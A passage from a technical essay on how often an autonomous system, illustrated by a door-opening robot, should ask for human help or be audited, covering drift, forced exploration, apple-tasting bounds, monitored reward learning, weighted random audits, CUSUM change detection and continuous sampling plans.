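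Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow far more complicated worlds. Their learner considers the most likely models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and plans for the worst case among them. It also samples one model of the world and one of the supervisor to estimate how well the supervisor would do, and asks for help if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the limit, the learner does at least as well as the supervisor, and its probability of asking goes to zero. If the percentage of belief covered is high enough, it is also very unlikely ever to be the first to cause a given kind of event, even one the designers couldn't describe in advance. In general, though, the calculation is far too large to carry out.

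*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows most clearly why requests for help fade. Its learner, Mentee, asks more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep gaining a fixed amount of information forever, and its probability of asking goes to zero.

In a test of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps, the supervisor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7 percent of its steps and earned more than the supervisor and three learners that explored by themselves. The theorem doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because it can still generalize badly and end up in a disaster when it acts alone.

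*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that only imitates its supervisor. It keeps a short list of plausible models of the supervisor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to that action. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help. Suppose the list has two models. One assigns 0.9 to a firm push and 0.1 to a gentle one, and the other assigns 0.7 and 0.3. The learner then pushes firmly with probability 0.7, pushes gently with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

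By the theorem, the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over an endless run is finite, where $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$. The imitator can still ask infinitely many questions, as long as they become rarer. In a simulated travel agency, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Three steps in eight involved a client, so it asked for help with roughly 4 percent of the recommendations.

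### Which kinds of drift the guarantees cover

These results are good evidence that letting requests for help fade can be harmless when the supervisor's answers follow a stable pattern the system can learn. They provide much less evidence about the kinds of drift that make an old competence estimate wrong.

| Change | Does the 2024 theorem allow it? | Does the familiarity test prompt a question? |
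|---|---|---|
| New kinds of doors | Yes, under the conditions on inputs | Yes, until they become familiar |
| Softer frames that look the same | Only if the supervisor's advice stays the same and similar doors still need similar care | No |
| A worn gripper | Only under the same limits | No |
| A stricter building manager | No, because the supervisor's policy changes | No |

New kinds of doors are the easiest case. The theorem doesn't require the mix of inputs to stay the same, and the robot asks for help whenever it meets a door unlike those in its stored answers, no matter how long it has worked alone. This is an advantage over a planner that uses only its average success rate.

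The theorem still applies when payoffs change from one decision to the next, but only within the limits of local generalization. In the earlier example, advice from a door 0.02 away could add at most 1 percentage point of risk. If softer wood raises the added risk to 10 points, the guarantee no longer holds.

Even within those limits, a robot with low regret may still do damage. Suppose the supervisor has always pushed firmly on a certain kind of door, but the wood is now softer and a firm push breaks one frame in ten. A robot that copies the old advice has no regret, because regret is measured against a supervisor who would keep pushing firmly. A real supervisor would notice the damage and change the advice, but that would violate the assumption that the supervisor's policy is fixed.

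These theorems are about choosing the right action, and they assume that an action has the same effect no matter who chose it. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption fairness and state it as a condition for their stronger results. But a worn gripper can make the robot's own firm push jerky. The robot's estimate of its competence is then out of date, even if it predicts the supervisor's choice perfectly.

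### Familiar inputs with a new meaning

A robot may need to ask for help because it has never seen a door like this one, or because the right way to open a familiar door may have changed. The familiarity test covers only the first case. Its stored answers never expire, so a firm push that a supervisor demonstrated three years ago still counts as evidence for a firm push today.

The 2024 algorithm can discover a change by chance through its random questions, but it reacts slowly. Suppose the robot has one feature to consider, plans for a million doors, and therefore asks at random about 10 percent of them. It has two candidate policies, which disagree at half the doors. After 200 days and 20,000 doors, it has asked about 2,000 random questions, and the second policy has been wrong on about 1,000 of them. Then the robot gets a new manager whose wishes match the second policy exactly.

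From then on, about five random answers a day count against the first policy. The two policies reach equal weight after another 200 days, and until then the robot mostly follows the first. Initially, it pushes the wrong way at about 45 of each day's 100 doors. The familiarity test doesn't stop the robot, because the old answers support the old actions.

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues can do better if its designer has foreseen the change. Its models of the supervisor can depend on the whole history, so one of them can describe a manager whose standards change on day 200. If that model is still on the list on day 200, its predictions differ from those of the model in which nothing changes, and the robot asks about a door it knows well. But to stay on the list, a model needs at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, so the list can hold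 at most $1/\alpha$ models. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, that is 100 models, too few to cover every day on which a manager might change their mind.

Cohen and Hutter also allow for worlds that change, and warn that an action the supervisor once took in some situation may no longer be safe there. To cover this case, their theorem assumes that the learner's set of models already includes the true world, with all its future changes.

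If the right answers keep changing unpredictably, no learner can reach the goal of these theorems. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) study a learner that sorts inputs into two groups while the correct dividing line moves. For lines through the center of a circle, they prove that a learner can guarantee an error rate that approaches zero only if the line's average movement per step also approaches zero. This holds even if the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, because it can't know which way the line will move next.

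Hanneke and colleagues' own algorithm for steady drift keeps asking about familiar inputs. It relearns the line in each batch of inputs, and predicts with the line from the previous batch until it finishes. At the start of each batch it asks about every input, and later only about those close to its current line. If the line moves by $\Delta$ per step and the inputs have $d$ features, the error rate and the share of inputs it asks about are both at most on the order of $\sqrt{\Delta d}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the line moved 100 times more slowly, this upper bound on questions would fall to about a tenth. They don't prove that every learner has to ask at a constant rate.

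The door robot could restart in a similar way whenever its supervisor's standards change. The 2024 theorem would then apply separately to each stable period, provided that the robot discards its old answers and policy weights. With one feature and a change every 100,000 doors, it would ask at random about 15 percent of doors, compared with 10 percent in a single stable run of a million. With a change every 10,000 doors, it would ask at about 22 percent. Neither rate would fall as long as the changes continued. The robot would also have to know when each change happened, which the familiarity test can't detect.

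## Forced exploration: asking for help when the system is confident

The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues asks some questions at random, which can reveal that a familiar door now needs different treatment. But a robot with a longer planned run asks these questions less often. Forced exploration keeps their rate steady. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the system uses a level of autonomy at which it gets human feedback, even when acting alone looks best.

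### Moving down a level to learn about acting alone

At each door, the planner still works out which permitted level has the lowest expected cost, $l^*$. The rule then sets the level that the robot uses:

$$l=\begin{cases}l_{\text{help}}&\text{with probability }\varepsilon,\\ l^*&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the door robot, $l_{\text{help}}$ should be supervised autonomy, because the robot then opens the door itself while a person sees the result. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the robot calls a supervisor to about five of its 100 doors a day. On the scale used in the driving simulation by Basich and colleagues, this adds a penalty of about 5 a day, plus 10 for each override.

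Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, has long used a similar rule called ε-greedy. The program occasionally tries an action that looks worse to learn how good that action is. The door robot uses supervision to learn how well it opens doors alone, rather than how good supervision is. This works only if it pushes the same way whether or not someone is watching.

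The risks differ too. A robot that tries a higher level of autonomy may do damage that nobody is there to stop, so gated exploration asks the supervisor first. Moving down a level takes up someone's time but is usually safer, because the person can step in before the door hits the wall, which a review afterward can't do. One exception is a fast-moving car that suddenly hands control to a driver who wasn't paying attention. Gated exploration can't replace forced exploration, because nothing happens when it draws a level the robot already has.

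Choosing doors at random also fixes the selective labels problem. A person sees every kind of opening with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, so the weight for a light door is 1/0.05, or 20, instead of 1/0. If $\varepsilon$ is the same at all doors, the success rate in the forced openings is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. The log has to mark the forced openings, because including openings that supervisors chose to watch would bias the estimate again.

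### Apple tasting

Computer scientists study this kind of one-sided feedback under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) traces the model to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000. A learner receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. It finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. It makes a mistake when it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one.

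For the door robot, calling a supervisor corresponds to tasting. The robot makes a mistake if it calls a supervisor to a door it would have opened well, or if it acts alone and damages the door. It learns whether it needed help only if it calls.

Suppose that a learner that always saw the truth would make at most $M_+$ needless calls and miss at most $M_-$ necessary ones. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to turn it into an apple-tasting learner whose expected number of mistakes over $T$ rounds is at most

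$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

The square root comes from balancing needless calls against repeated mistakes. If the robot adds random calls with probability $p$, it makes at most about $pT$ extra needless calls. Whenever its current rule wrongly leaves a door to the robot, it repeats that mistake about $1/p$ times before a random call exposes it. The rule needs at most $M_-$ such corrections, so the extra calls and repeated mistakes total at most about $pT+M_-/p$. This sum is smallest at $p=\sqrt{M_-/T}$, where each term equals $\sqrt{TM_-}$.

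For 10,000 doors and four corrections, the best $p$ is 2 percent. The robot then makes at most about 200 needless random calls and damages at most about 200 doors, whereas with full feedback it would have damaged at most four. Helmbold and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If every deterministic learner with full feedback can be forced to make at least $M_+$ needless calls or miss at least $M_-$ necessary ones, then every apple-tasting learner's expected number of mistakes in the worst case is at least $\tfrac12\min\{\tfrac12\sqrt{TM_-},\,M_+\}$.

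Raman and colleagues found that, when some rule in the learner's class is always right, the unavoidable number of mistakes either stays below a constant, grows as $\sqrt T$, or grows in proportion to $T$. In the last case, the learner can't learn the task. Suppose exactly one door on an endless campus needs a supervisor. The robot gets no feedback where it acts alone, so its mistakes grow as $\sqrt T$. If every door but one needs a supervisor, the robot can call a supervisor at every door, and a single needless call reveals the exception. With full feedback, the robot would make at most one mistake in either case.

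On a finite campus the number of mistakes is bounded, because the robot could have someone watch each door once, though the bound may be large. When the labels contain errors, the best a learner can guarantee is roughly $\sqrt T$ more mistakes than the best fixed rule.

Until recently, almost all the learners for this problem relied on random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) showed that a learner can work without them. In one easy case, the learner counts how often it has ignored each candidate rule's call to taste, and follows that call once the count reaches $\sqrt T$. With perfect labels, avoiding randomness increases the number of mistakes by at most a factor of about $\sqrt{\log T}$. The increase is much larger when even the best rule makes mistakes. If that rule is wrong 1,000 times in a million rounds, the bounds are on the order of 2,000 mistakes with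 randomness and 32,000 without, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A robot that knows the day's deliveries in advance could also choose which doors to visit first. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) proved in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* that choosing the order makes some tasks easier. They found four possible growth rates instead of three, and the extra one is at most logarithmic in the number of apples.

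In all of this work, the learner is compared with a rule that never changes. The best probability of a random call, $\sqrt{M_-/T}$, therefore approaches zero as the run gets longer, much like the rate of questions in the theorems on avoiding catastrophe.

### Rules that never look again

A learner that makes no exploratory calls may never correct its mistakes, however much data it collects. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues prove this in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) for a lender that grants a loan when its model's predicted probability of repayment is above a cut-off. The lender sees repayments only on the loans it grants, then retrains the model on those loans and applies the same cut-off again.

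Suppose the lender starts out stricter than it should be, and that its learning method changes the rule only when it finds errors in the data. If the model predicts every granted loan correctly, there is no error to learn from, so the lender never reconsiders the people it refused. More generally, let $\delta_t$ be the chance that retraining step $t$ turns some refusal into an acceptance. The probability that the rule is still wrong after $T$ steps is then greater than

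$$1-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\delta_t.$$

Kilbertus and colleagues illustrated the problem using credit scores between 300 and 820 and a lender that needs 70 percent of its loans repaid. They collected 10,000 simulated scores for each of several starting cut-offs. Cut-offs of 650 or higher led to models that were practically useless for later decisions, while some lower cut-offs led to nearly optimal decisions.

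An *exploring policy* solves this by giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. The lender can then reweight the outcomes by the probability of seeing them and get as close as it likes to the best rule. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that complete randomness would be unacceptable in some settings, such as deciding whether to release defendants. They suggest policies that always accept applicants who look good and use chance only for the rest.

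The door robot's situation is the reverse, because its outcomes are hidden when it acts alone. It can therefore always call a supervisor at doubtful doors and randomize its calls only where it is confident. Collecting labels this way doesn't require taking a risk like releasing a dangerous defendant.

Kilbertus and colleagues note that an exploring policy doesn't strictly need randomness and could, for example, accept every $n$-th case. This works only if the order of the cases has no pattern that matches the count. If a robot opens the same 100 doors in the same order each day and a supervisor watches every hundredth opening, the supervisor will always see the same door.

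A system may also stop collecting feedback because stopping is optimal. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies a decision-maker that faces a stream of indistinguishable cases with a fixed but unknown success rate. It learns a case's outcome only if it accepts the case.

The door robot fits this model if a supervisor prevents all damage. Let $y$ be 1 if an unaided opening would be bad and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be the cost of supervision as a fraction of the cost of a bad opening. Compared with acting alone, supervision then gains $y-c$. After $n$ observations, with $\hat p$ the estimated rate of bad openings, the value of the best policy is

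$$V(n,\hat p)=\max\{\hat p-c+\gamma\,E[V(n+1,\hat p')],\;0\}.$$

Here $\hat p'$ is the estimate after the next label, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later gains count for less. Once the first option falls below zero, the robot should stop calling supervisors. It then gets no more labels, so its estimate never changes and it never starts calling again.

Suppose a bad opening counts as a loss of 1, supervising an opening counts as a loss of 0.1, and the robot has its usual record of 47 good openings and one bad. Its estimated rate of bad openings is 0.04, so supervising another opening has an expected immediate net loss of 0.06. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, one of the values Wei uses for illustration, even learning the true rate exactly would be worth only about 0.015. The robot should therefore stop asking permanently, despite the 4 percent chance that its true rate of bad openings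 is above 0.10 and it should have kept a supervisor. With $\gamma$ at 0.9999, the same knowledge would be worth about 7.8, so asking for longer could be worthwhile.

If the decision-maker doesn't discount the future and cares only about its average result over an endless run, Wei proves that the best policies accept cases with positive probability, regardless of past outcomes. Any finite number of extra acceptances leaves that average unchanged, while stopping by mistake lowers it permanently. The theorem doesn't establish how large the probability should be.

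To keep the feedback coming, designers therefore have to change the planner's objective or override it with a rule such as forced exploration.

### Rewards that exist but go unseen

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the learner sees every reward. In 2024, researchers at the University of Alberta introduced the *monitored Markov decision process* for cases where it doesn't. An ordinary Markov decision process describes how actions lead from one situation to another and what reward each action earns. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the learner sees the reward:

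$$\hat r_t=r_t^{e}\quad\text{or}\quad \hat r_t=\bot.$$

$r_t^e$ is the true reward from the environment, and $\bot$ means that the learner did not see this reward. The monitor can also add its own reward $r_t^m$, such as a charge for someone's time. The learner tries to maximize the total of $r_t^e+r_t^m$, including the rewards it never sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The learner can no longer see the rewards, but the task is the same and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. For the door robot, an unwatched scratch therefore counts fully against it, and a blank in the log is neither a success nor a reward of zero.

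A common way to explore is to treat uncertain options as good until the results show otherwise, which is called optimism. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this can fail. A learner stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It can see a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic learner assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one without pushing the button. Because it sees no reward, its estimate of that coin's value never falls, and it keeps taking the small coin.

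Optimism would fail in a similar way for the door robot. In the formula by Rigter and colleagues, uncertainty about a controller counts in the controller's favor. This works because their robot sees whether it succeeded. If the door robot treated its ageing estimate this way, it would become more willing to act alone as its evidence got older, and acting alone would bring no labels to correct the estimate.

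Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploring from earning rewards. Their learner tracks which combination of situation and action it has tried least, and sometimes goes directly to it even when doing so seems likely to reduce its reward. The combinations include the state of the monitor, so the learner also tries actions with the monitor on.

Kazemipour and colleagues add pessimism with an algorithm that assumes the worst possible reward for any action whose reward it has never seen and is optimistic about the others. Pessimism alone could keep the algorithm from ever trying such actions, so in some episodes it ignores ordinary rewards and seeks out rewards it hasn't seen. If some rewards are impossible to see, the algorithm eventually settles on the best policy for the worst case.

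In one test, a learner had to reach a treasure on a small grid while avoiding a snake and several cells with a penalty it could never see. A button turned on a monitor that, in one version, showed rewards only 5 percent of the time. The new algorithm learned to avoid the hidden penalties, while the 2024 algorithm kept walking into them. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. When it knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30 percent fewer steps on the 5 percent version. A robot that knows its supervisor's schedule might have a similar advantage, but all these tests used small simulated worlds.

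The algorithm also doesn't address drift. It stops being pessimistic about a reward after observing it once, and it never discards old observations. In the experiments, the number of episodes it set aside for observing grew only as the logarithm of the total. With a natural logarithm, that would be about nine of the first 10,000 episodes.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested larger tasks with a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot gained 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 for each step in which it asked someone to show it the reward. A robot that learned to predict its rewards soon stopped asking and went on watering correctly. This was the best behavior in this test because the plants' needs never changed. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zeros asked all the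 time, because watering seemed to earn nothing when it didn't ask.

In another test, people monitored only half the room, and the other half also contained cacti, which the robot should not water. The robot never saw a penalty for watering a cactus, and it watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then trained 500 reward models and had the robot plan using the most pessimistic of a few picked at random. In a room with several kinds of unfamiliar plants, the robot had watered one kind as much as the ordinary plants before this change. The cautious robot gave that kind about a fifth as much water and still watered the ordinary plants. This caution helps with things that look new, but the models would probably all predict similar rewards for a familiar door whose frame is now softer.

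### How often to ask in a changing world

The apple-tasting formula can be adapted to a world that keeps changing. If the robot needs corrections at a steady rate of $\nu$ per opening, then $M_-=\nu T$, and the best probability of a random call becomes $\sqrt{\nu}$. This probability no longer depends on the length of the run, so the calls don't become rarer as the run gets longer.

A more useful version includes costs. Let $c$ be the cost of one forced call, $\nu$ the chance per opening that the robot's competence falls, $L$ the extra loss per opening until someone notices, and $m$ the number of labels needed to notice. The calls cost $\varepsilon c$ per opening on average. After a fall, the robot needs about $m/\varepsilon$ openings to collect $m$ labels, and loses $L$ on each. The total cost per opening is therefore about

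$$C(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon c+\frac{\nu L m}{\varepsilon}.$$

Setting the derivative $c-\nu Lm/\varepsilon^2$ to zero gives

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{\nu L m}{c}}.$$

The door robot example uses $c=1$, the cost of supervising one action in the driving simulation. If a bad opening means a loss of 10 and the success rate falls from 0.96 to 0.80, the extra loss $L$ is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6. A reasonable value for $m$ is 30 labels. An alarm set to go off at four or more bad openings out of 30 would detect this fall about 88 percent of the time, and would go off about 3 percent of the time if nothing had changed. With one change every 10,000 openings, $\nu$ is 0.0001 and the best $\varepsilon$ is about 7 percent.

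| Average time between changes | Best $\varepsilon$ | Openings until someone notices | Cost per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 2.2% | 1,370 | 0.04 |
| 100 days | 6.9% | 433 | 0.14 |
| 10 days | 21.9% | 137 | 0.44 |

At the best rate, forced calls and unnoticed changes contribute equally to the robot's total loss. The designer may have to guess $\nu$, but a poor guess adds fairly little to that loss. If the guess is four times too high or too low, $\varepsilon$ is off by a factor of two and the total loss is 25 percent above the minimum.

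The calculation treats all doors alike, which matters most for rare ones. Suppose the robot opens one glass door a day, and the right way to open them changes about every 100 days. Per glass door opened, $\nu$ is 0.01 and the best $\varepsilon$ is 69 percent. At the general rate of 7 percent, the robot would need more than a year to collect 30 labels for glass doors. A single rate for the whole campus would therefore collect too few labels for rare doors, even if it collected enough for common ones.

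The formula also assumes that every change is a sudden fall of the same size. A fall half as large causes half the loss per opening but takes about four times as many labels to notice, so $\varepsilon^*$ rises by a factor of about 1.4. Below some size, it is better to tolerate a fall than to look for it. The formula leaves out false alarms, the cost of repairs, mistakes by the supervisor and the damage that supervisors prevent during forced calls. It also does not hold if a second change is likely before anyone notices the first. If $\nu Lm$ exceeds $c$, the robot should work under supervision all the time.

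Over $T$ openings with $\Upsilon=\nu T$ changes, the formula above has a minimum of $2\sqrt{cLm\,\Upsilon T}$. This grows at a rate similar to the standard regret bounds for *bandit problems*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. When the payoffs change abruptly $\Upsilon$ times, those bounds also grow as $\sqrt{\Upsilon T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. But a bandit player sees the payoff of whatever it chooses, so it can notice when its favorite option gets worse, and it explores to find out whether another has improved. The bandit bounds don't apply directly to the door robot, because it gets no feedback from its favorite option, acting alone.

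### Evidence from hiring

Evidence from real decisions is harder to find than theorems. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large US company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10 percent of the interviews led to a hire. The company never learned whether it would have hired the people it didn't interview.

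Li and colleagues trained two models on the applications from 2016 and 2017 and then used them to choose which later applicants to interview. One model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for applicants who were unlike those in its data, because the company would learn more from interviewing them. Both models updated their predictions after every 100 applicants.

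| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration didn't raise the hiring rate over these 16 months: the exploring model did much better than the recruiters, but the model without exploration did better still. Exploration did change who got an interview, and so which groups the company would have learned about. Li and colleagues expect it to be more useful where data are sparse or where the link between an applicant's features and the outcome changes. They say that with plentiful data and stable quality, a model that doesn't explore may do as well or better.

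The study was retrospective, so neither model affected who got an interview. Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates by reweighting the outcomes of applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. Two other estimation methods also favored the models over the recruiters. The models could learn only from applicants whom both they and the recruiters had chosen. If the exploring model selected 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it got five labels. This slowed its learning, so the study may understate what exploration could achieve in use.

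The bonus also differs from a constant $\varepsilon$ because it is largest for unusual applicants and shrinks as the model gets more data about them, so a similar bonus would send the robot's supervisor mostly to unfamiliar doors. Even so, in an extension to the working-paper version, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) simulated changes in applicants' potential over time and found that exploring algorithms learned about these changes more effectively. That result is most directly relevant to drift, although the researchers created the changes themselves.

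## Random audits: what a small sample of reviewed actions can show

In a random audit, the robot opens doors alone, and a person later judges a random sample of the results. In forced exploration, a supervisor comes to the door before the robot opens it. The auditor can't prevent any damage, but the robot never waits for anyone, and one person can check the day's sample in a single round.

As with forced exploration, choosing at random repairs the selective labels, because every opening has a known chance of review.

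### The weighted estimate

Suppose the robot has opened $N$ doors. Let $V_i$ be 1 if opening $i$ was bad and 0 if it was good. Let $B_i$ be 1 if the draw picked that opening for review, and let $q_i$ be the chance of that. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{B_iV_i}{q_i}.$$

Each failure that a reviewer finds counts as $1/q_i$ failures, where $q_i$ is the probability that opening $i$ is reviewed. $B_i$ equals 1 if the opening is reviewed and 0 otherwise. The probability of review is the same whether or not the opening was bad, so $B_i/q_i$ averages exactly 1 and the estimate is right on average. If four of the day's 100 openings are bad and each opening has a 5 percent chance of review, the reviewer finds an average of 0.2 bad openings a day. Each counts as 20, which gives the correct total of four.

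The estimate for a single day can still be far off. If the draws are independent, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\,\frac{1-q_i}{q_i}=\frac{d(1-q)}{Nq}.$$

The last form applies when every opening has the same chance $q$ of review, and $d$ is the true failure rate. At the door robot's failure rate of 4 percent, the standard deviation of a one-day estimate is 0.087, more than twice the rate. On about 81 percent of days the reviewer finds no failures and the estimate is zero. On the other days the estimate is at least 0.20. The standard deviation falls to 0.016 after 30 days and below 0.005 after a year.

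The company can estimate the failure rate more precisely with the same number of audits by reviewing risky openings more often. The variance of the estimate is lowest when the number of audits in each group $h$ is proportional to $N_h\sqrt{d_h(1-d_h)}$, where $N_h$ is the number of openings in the group and $d_h$ is their failure rate. In the earlier example with 80 light doors and 20 heavy ones, the robot failed at 2 percent of the light doors and 30 percent of the heavy ones. Out of 20 audits over four days, about 11 should go to light doors and nine to heavy ones. Each heavy door then has an 11 percent chance of review and each light door about 3 percent, and the variance is roughly 40 percent lower than if the company chose the 20 audits at random from all the doors.

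This rule needs a rough guess at the failure rates, which may be out of date. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every group has some chance of review and the company weights each failure using the actual chance that opening had of being reviewed.

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, used this approach on SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that they operate. They sampled 107 of its 4,393 sessions, choosing hard ones more often, and corrected for this by multiplying each result by the number of sessions in its group divided by the number sampled. The agent's answers met 92 percent of the points on a checklist, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. AI models judged the answers, with no human reviewers. They did not count unseen outcomes as successes, because users who fail without reporting it are the first to leave.

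### How quickly audits reveal a fall

Suppose the door robot's true success rate falls from 0.96 to 0.80, and a person audits five of its 100 openings each day. The robot adds each audited opening to its Beta(48,2) record as one observation and ignores the other 95. If it counted each audit as 20 observations, its estimate would look far more certain than five audits a day can justify.

After $n$ audits, the estimate is on average $(48+0.8n)/(50+n)$, which reaches the threshold of 0.90 at $n=30$. By then six days have passed and the robot has mishandled about 120 doors. In general, the number of audits is

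$$n=n_0\,\frac{m-c}{c-p},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of observations behind the old estimate $m$, $c$ is the threshold and $p$ is the new success rate. A longer record therefore delays the correction. With Beta(480,20), which has the same mean of 0.96 but rests on 500 observations, the robot needs 300 audits, or 60 days, and mishandles about 1,200 doors in that time. Discounting old labels shortens this delay.

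A change detector avoids it by testing whether the rate has changed recently. One standard detector, the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score. A simple version for the door robot adds 9 points for each bad audited opening and subtracts 1 for each good one. The score never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches 27. The 9 comes from comparing success rates of 0.80 and 0.96. A bad opening is five times as likely at the lower rate, a good one is 1.2 times as likely at the higher rate, and $\ln 5/\ln 1.2$ is about 8.8.

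| Method | Audits until it reacts | Days | Bad openings by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Beta(48,2) | 30 | 6 | 120 |
| Mean of Beta(480,20) | 300 | 60 | 1,200 |
| CUSUM | 25 | 5 | 100 |

Because the score can't fall below zero, years of good work don't slow the alarm. If nothing has changed, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 1,870 audits, or roughly once a year. Smaller changes take longer to detect, with a fall to 0.90 taking about 100 audits, or 20 days.

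These figures are calculated on the assumption that failures occur independently. If failures cluster, for example because one wet day spoils many openings, false alarms are more frequent. Ren and Ahn split SharpInsight's users at random into two halves 4,000 times. There was no real difference between the halves, but a test that treated each exchange as independent found a difference in at least one of seven measures in 98 percent of the splits. When they compared users instead of exchanges and recalibrated the test, false alarms fell to 4.5 percent. The corrected test was much less sensitive, however. With more than 8,000 logged exchanges, the agent's failure rate had to rise from 3.6 to 6.8 percent before the test would detect the rise four times out of five.

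### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so serious that a company wants evidence that they are very rare, such as fewer than one in 10,000 openings. An audit will usually find no such failures. The weighted estimate of the failure rate is then zero, and so is the usual estimate of its variance, as if the company were certain that the robot never failed.

A better question is how high the failure rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. If the rate is $d$, the chance that $n$ independent audits are all clean is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

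$$(1-d)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad d\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls it very accurate for large samples.

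The door robot therefore needs about 30,000 clean audits to support a rate below one in 10,000. At five audits a day, that takes more than 16 years, and even reviewing every opening would take 300 days. The robot is also unlikely to pass unless its true rate is well below the target. At a true rate of one in 20,000, the chance that all 30,000 audits are clean is only about 22 percent.

Earlier evidence can shorten the wait. If the company already had 20,000 clean openings on record, it would need only 10,000 more, provided that the doors, the gripper and the supervisor's standards had not changed. The rule of three also assumes that these stay the same, and few robots would meet that condition for 16 years.

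Tests of AI agents often use much smaller samples. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of an agent on office tasks such as correcting a contract price. On many tasks the agent did no damage in eight runs, but the 95 percent interval for the damage rate still reached 37 percent. With 16 clean runs, it reached 21 percent. On another task the agent did damage in four of 32 runs. At that rate, it would get through eight runs without damage about a third of the time.

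Small samples are more useful for finding common failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing the research that AI does inside AI companies. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. The door robot's failure rates are lower, so the same chance of finding a failure would require many more audits.

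| True failure rate | Audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure | Time at five a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 4 days |
| 4% | 113 | 23 days |
| 1% | 459 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 25 years |

When failures are rare, auditors under the proposal would rely more on warning signs to choose what to audit. They would still pick some of the work at random, either overall or within each part of the organization, so that they can follow trends.

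### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories faced a similar problem long before robots worked alone, because inspecting every unit is expensive. In 1943, the quality engineer Harold Dodge published a plan, now called CSP-1, that adjusts the amount of inspection to the results. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the procedure. The inspector checks every unit until $i$ units in a row are good, then checks only a fraction $f$ of them. If a checked unit is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every unit.

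The average amount of inspection follows from the length of the two phases. With a failure rate of $d$, the average wait for $i$ good openings in a row is

$$u=\frac{1-(1-d)^i}{d\,(1-d)^i}.$$

In the sampling phase, each opening has a chance $fd$ of being both bad and inspected, so this phase lasts $v=1/(fd)$ openings on average. The inspector sees all of the first phase and a fraction $f$ of the second. The average share inspected is therefore

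$$F=\frac{u+fv}{u+v}=\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-d)^i}.$$

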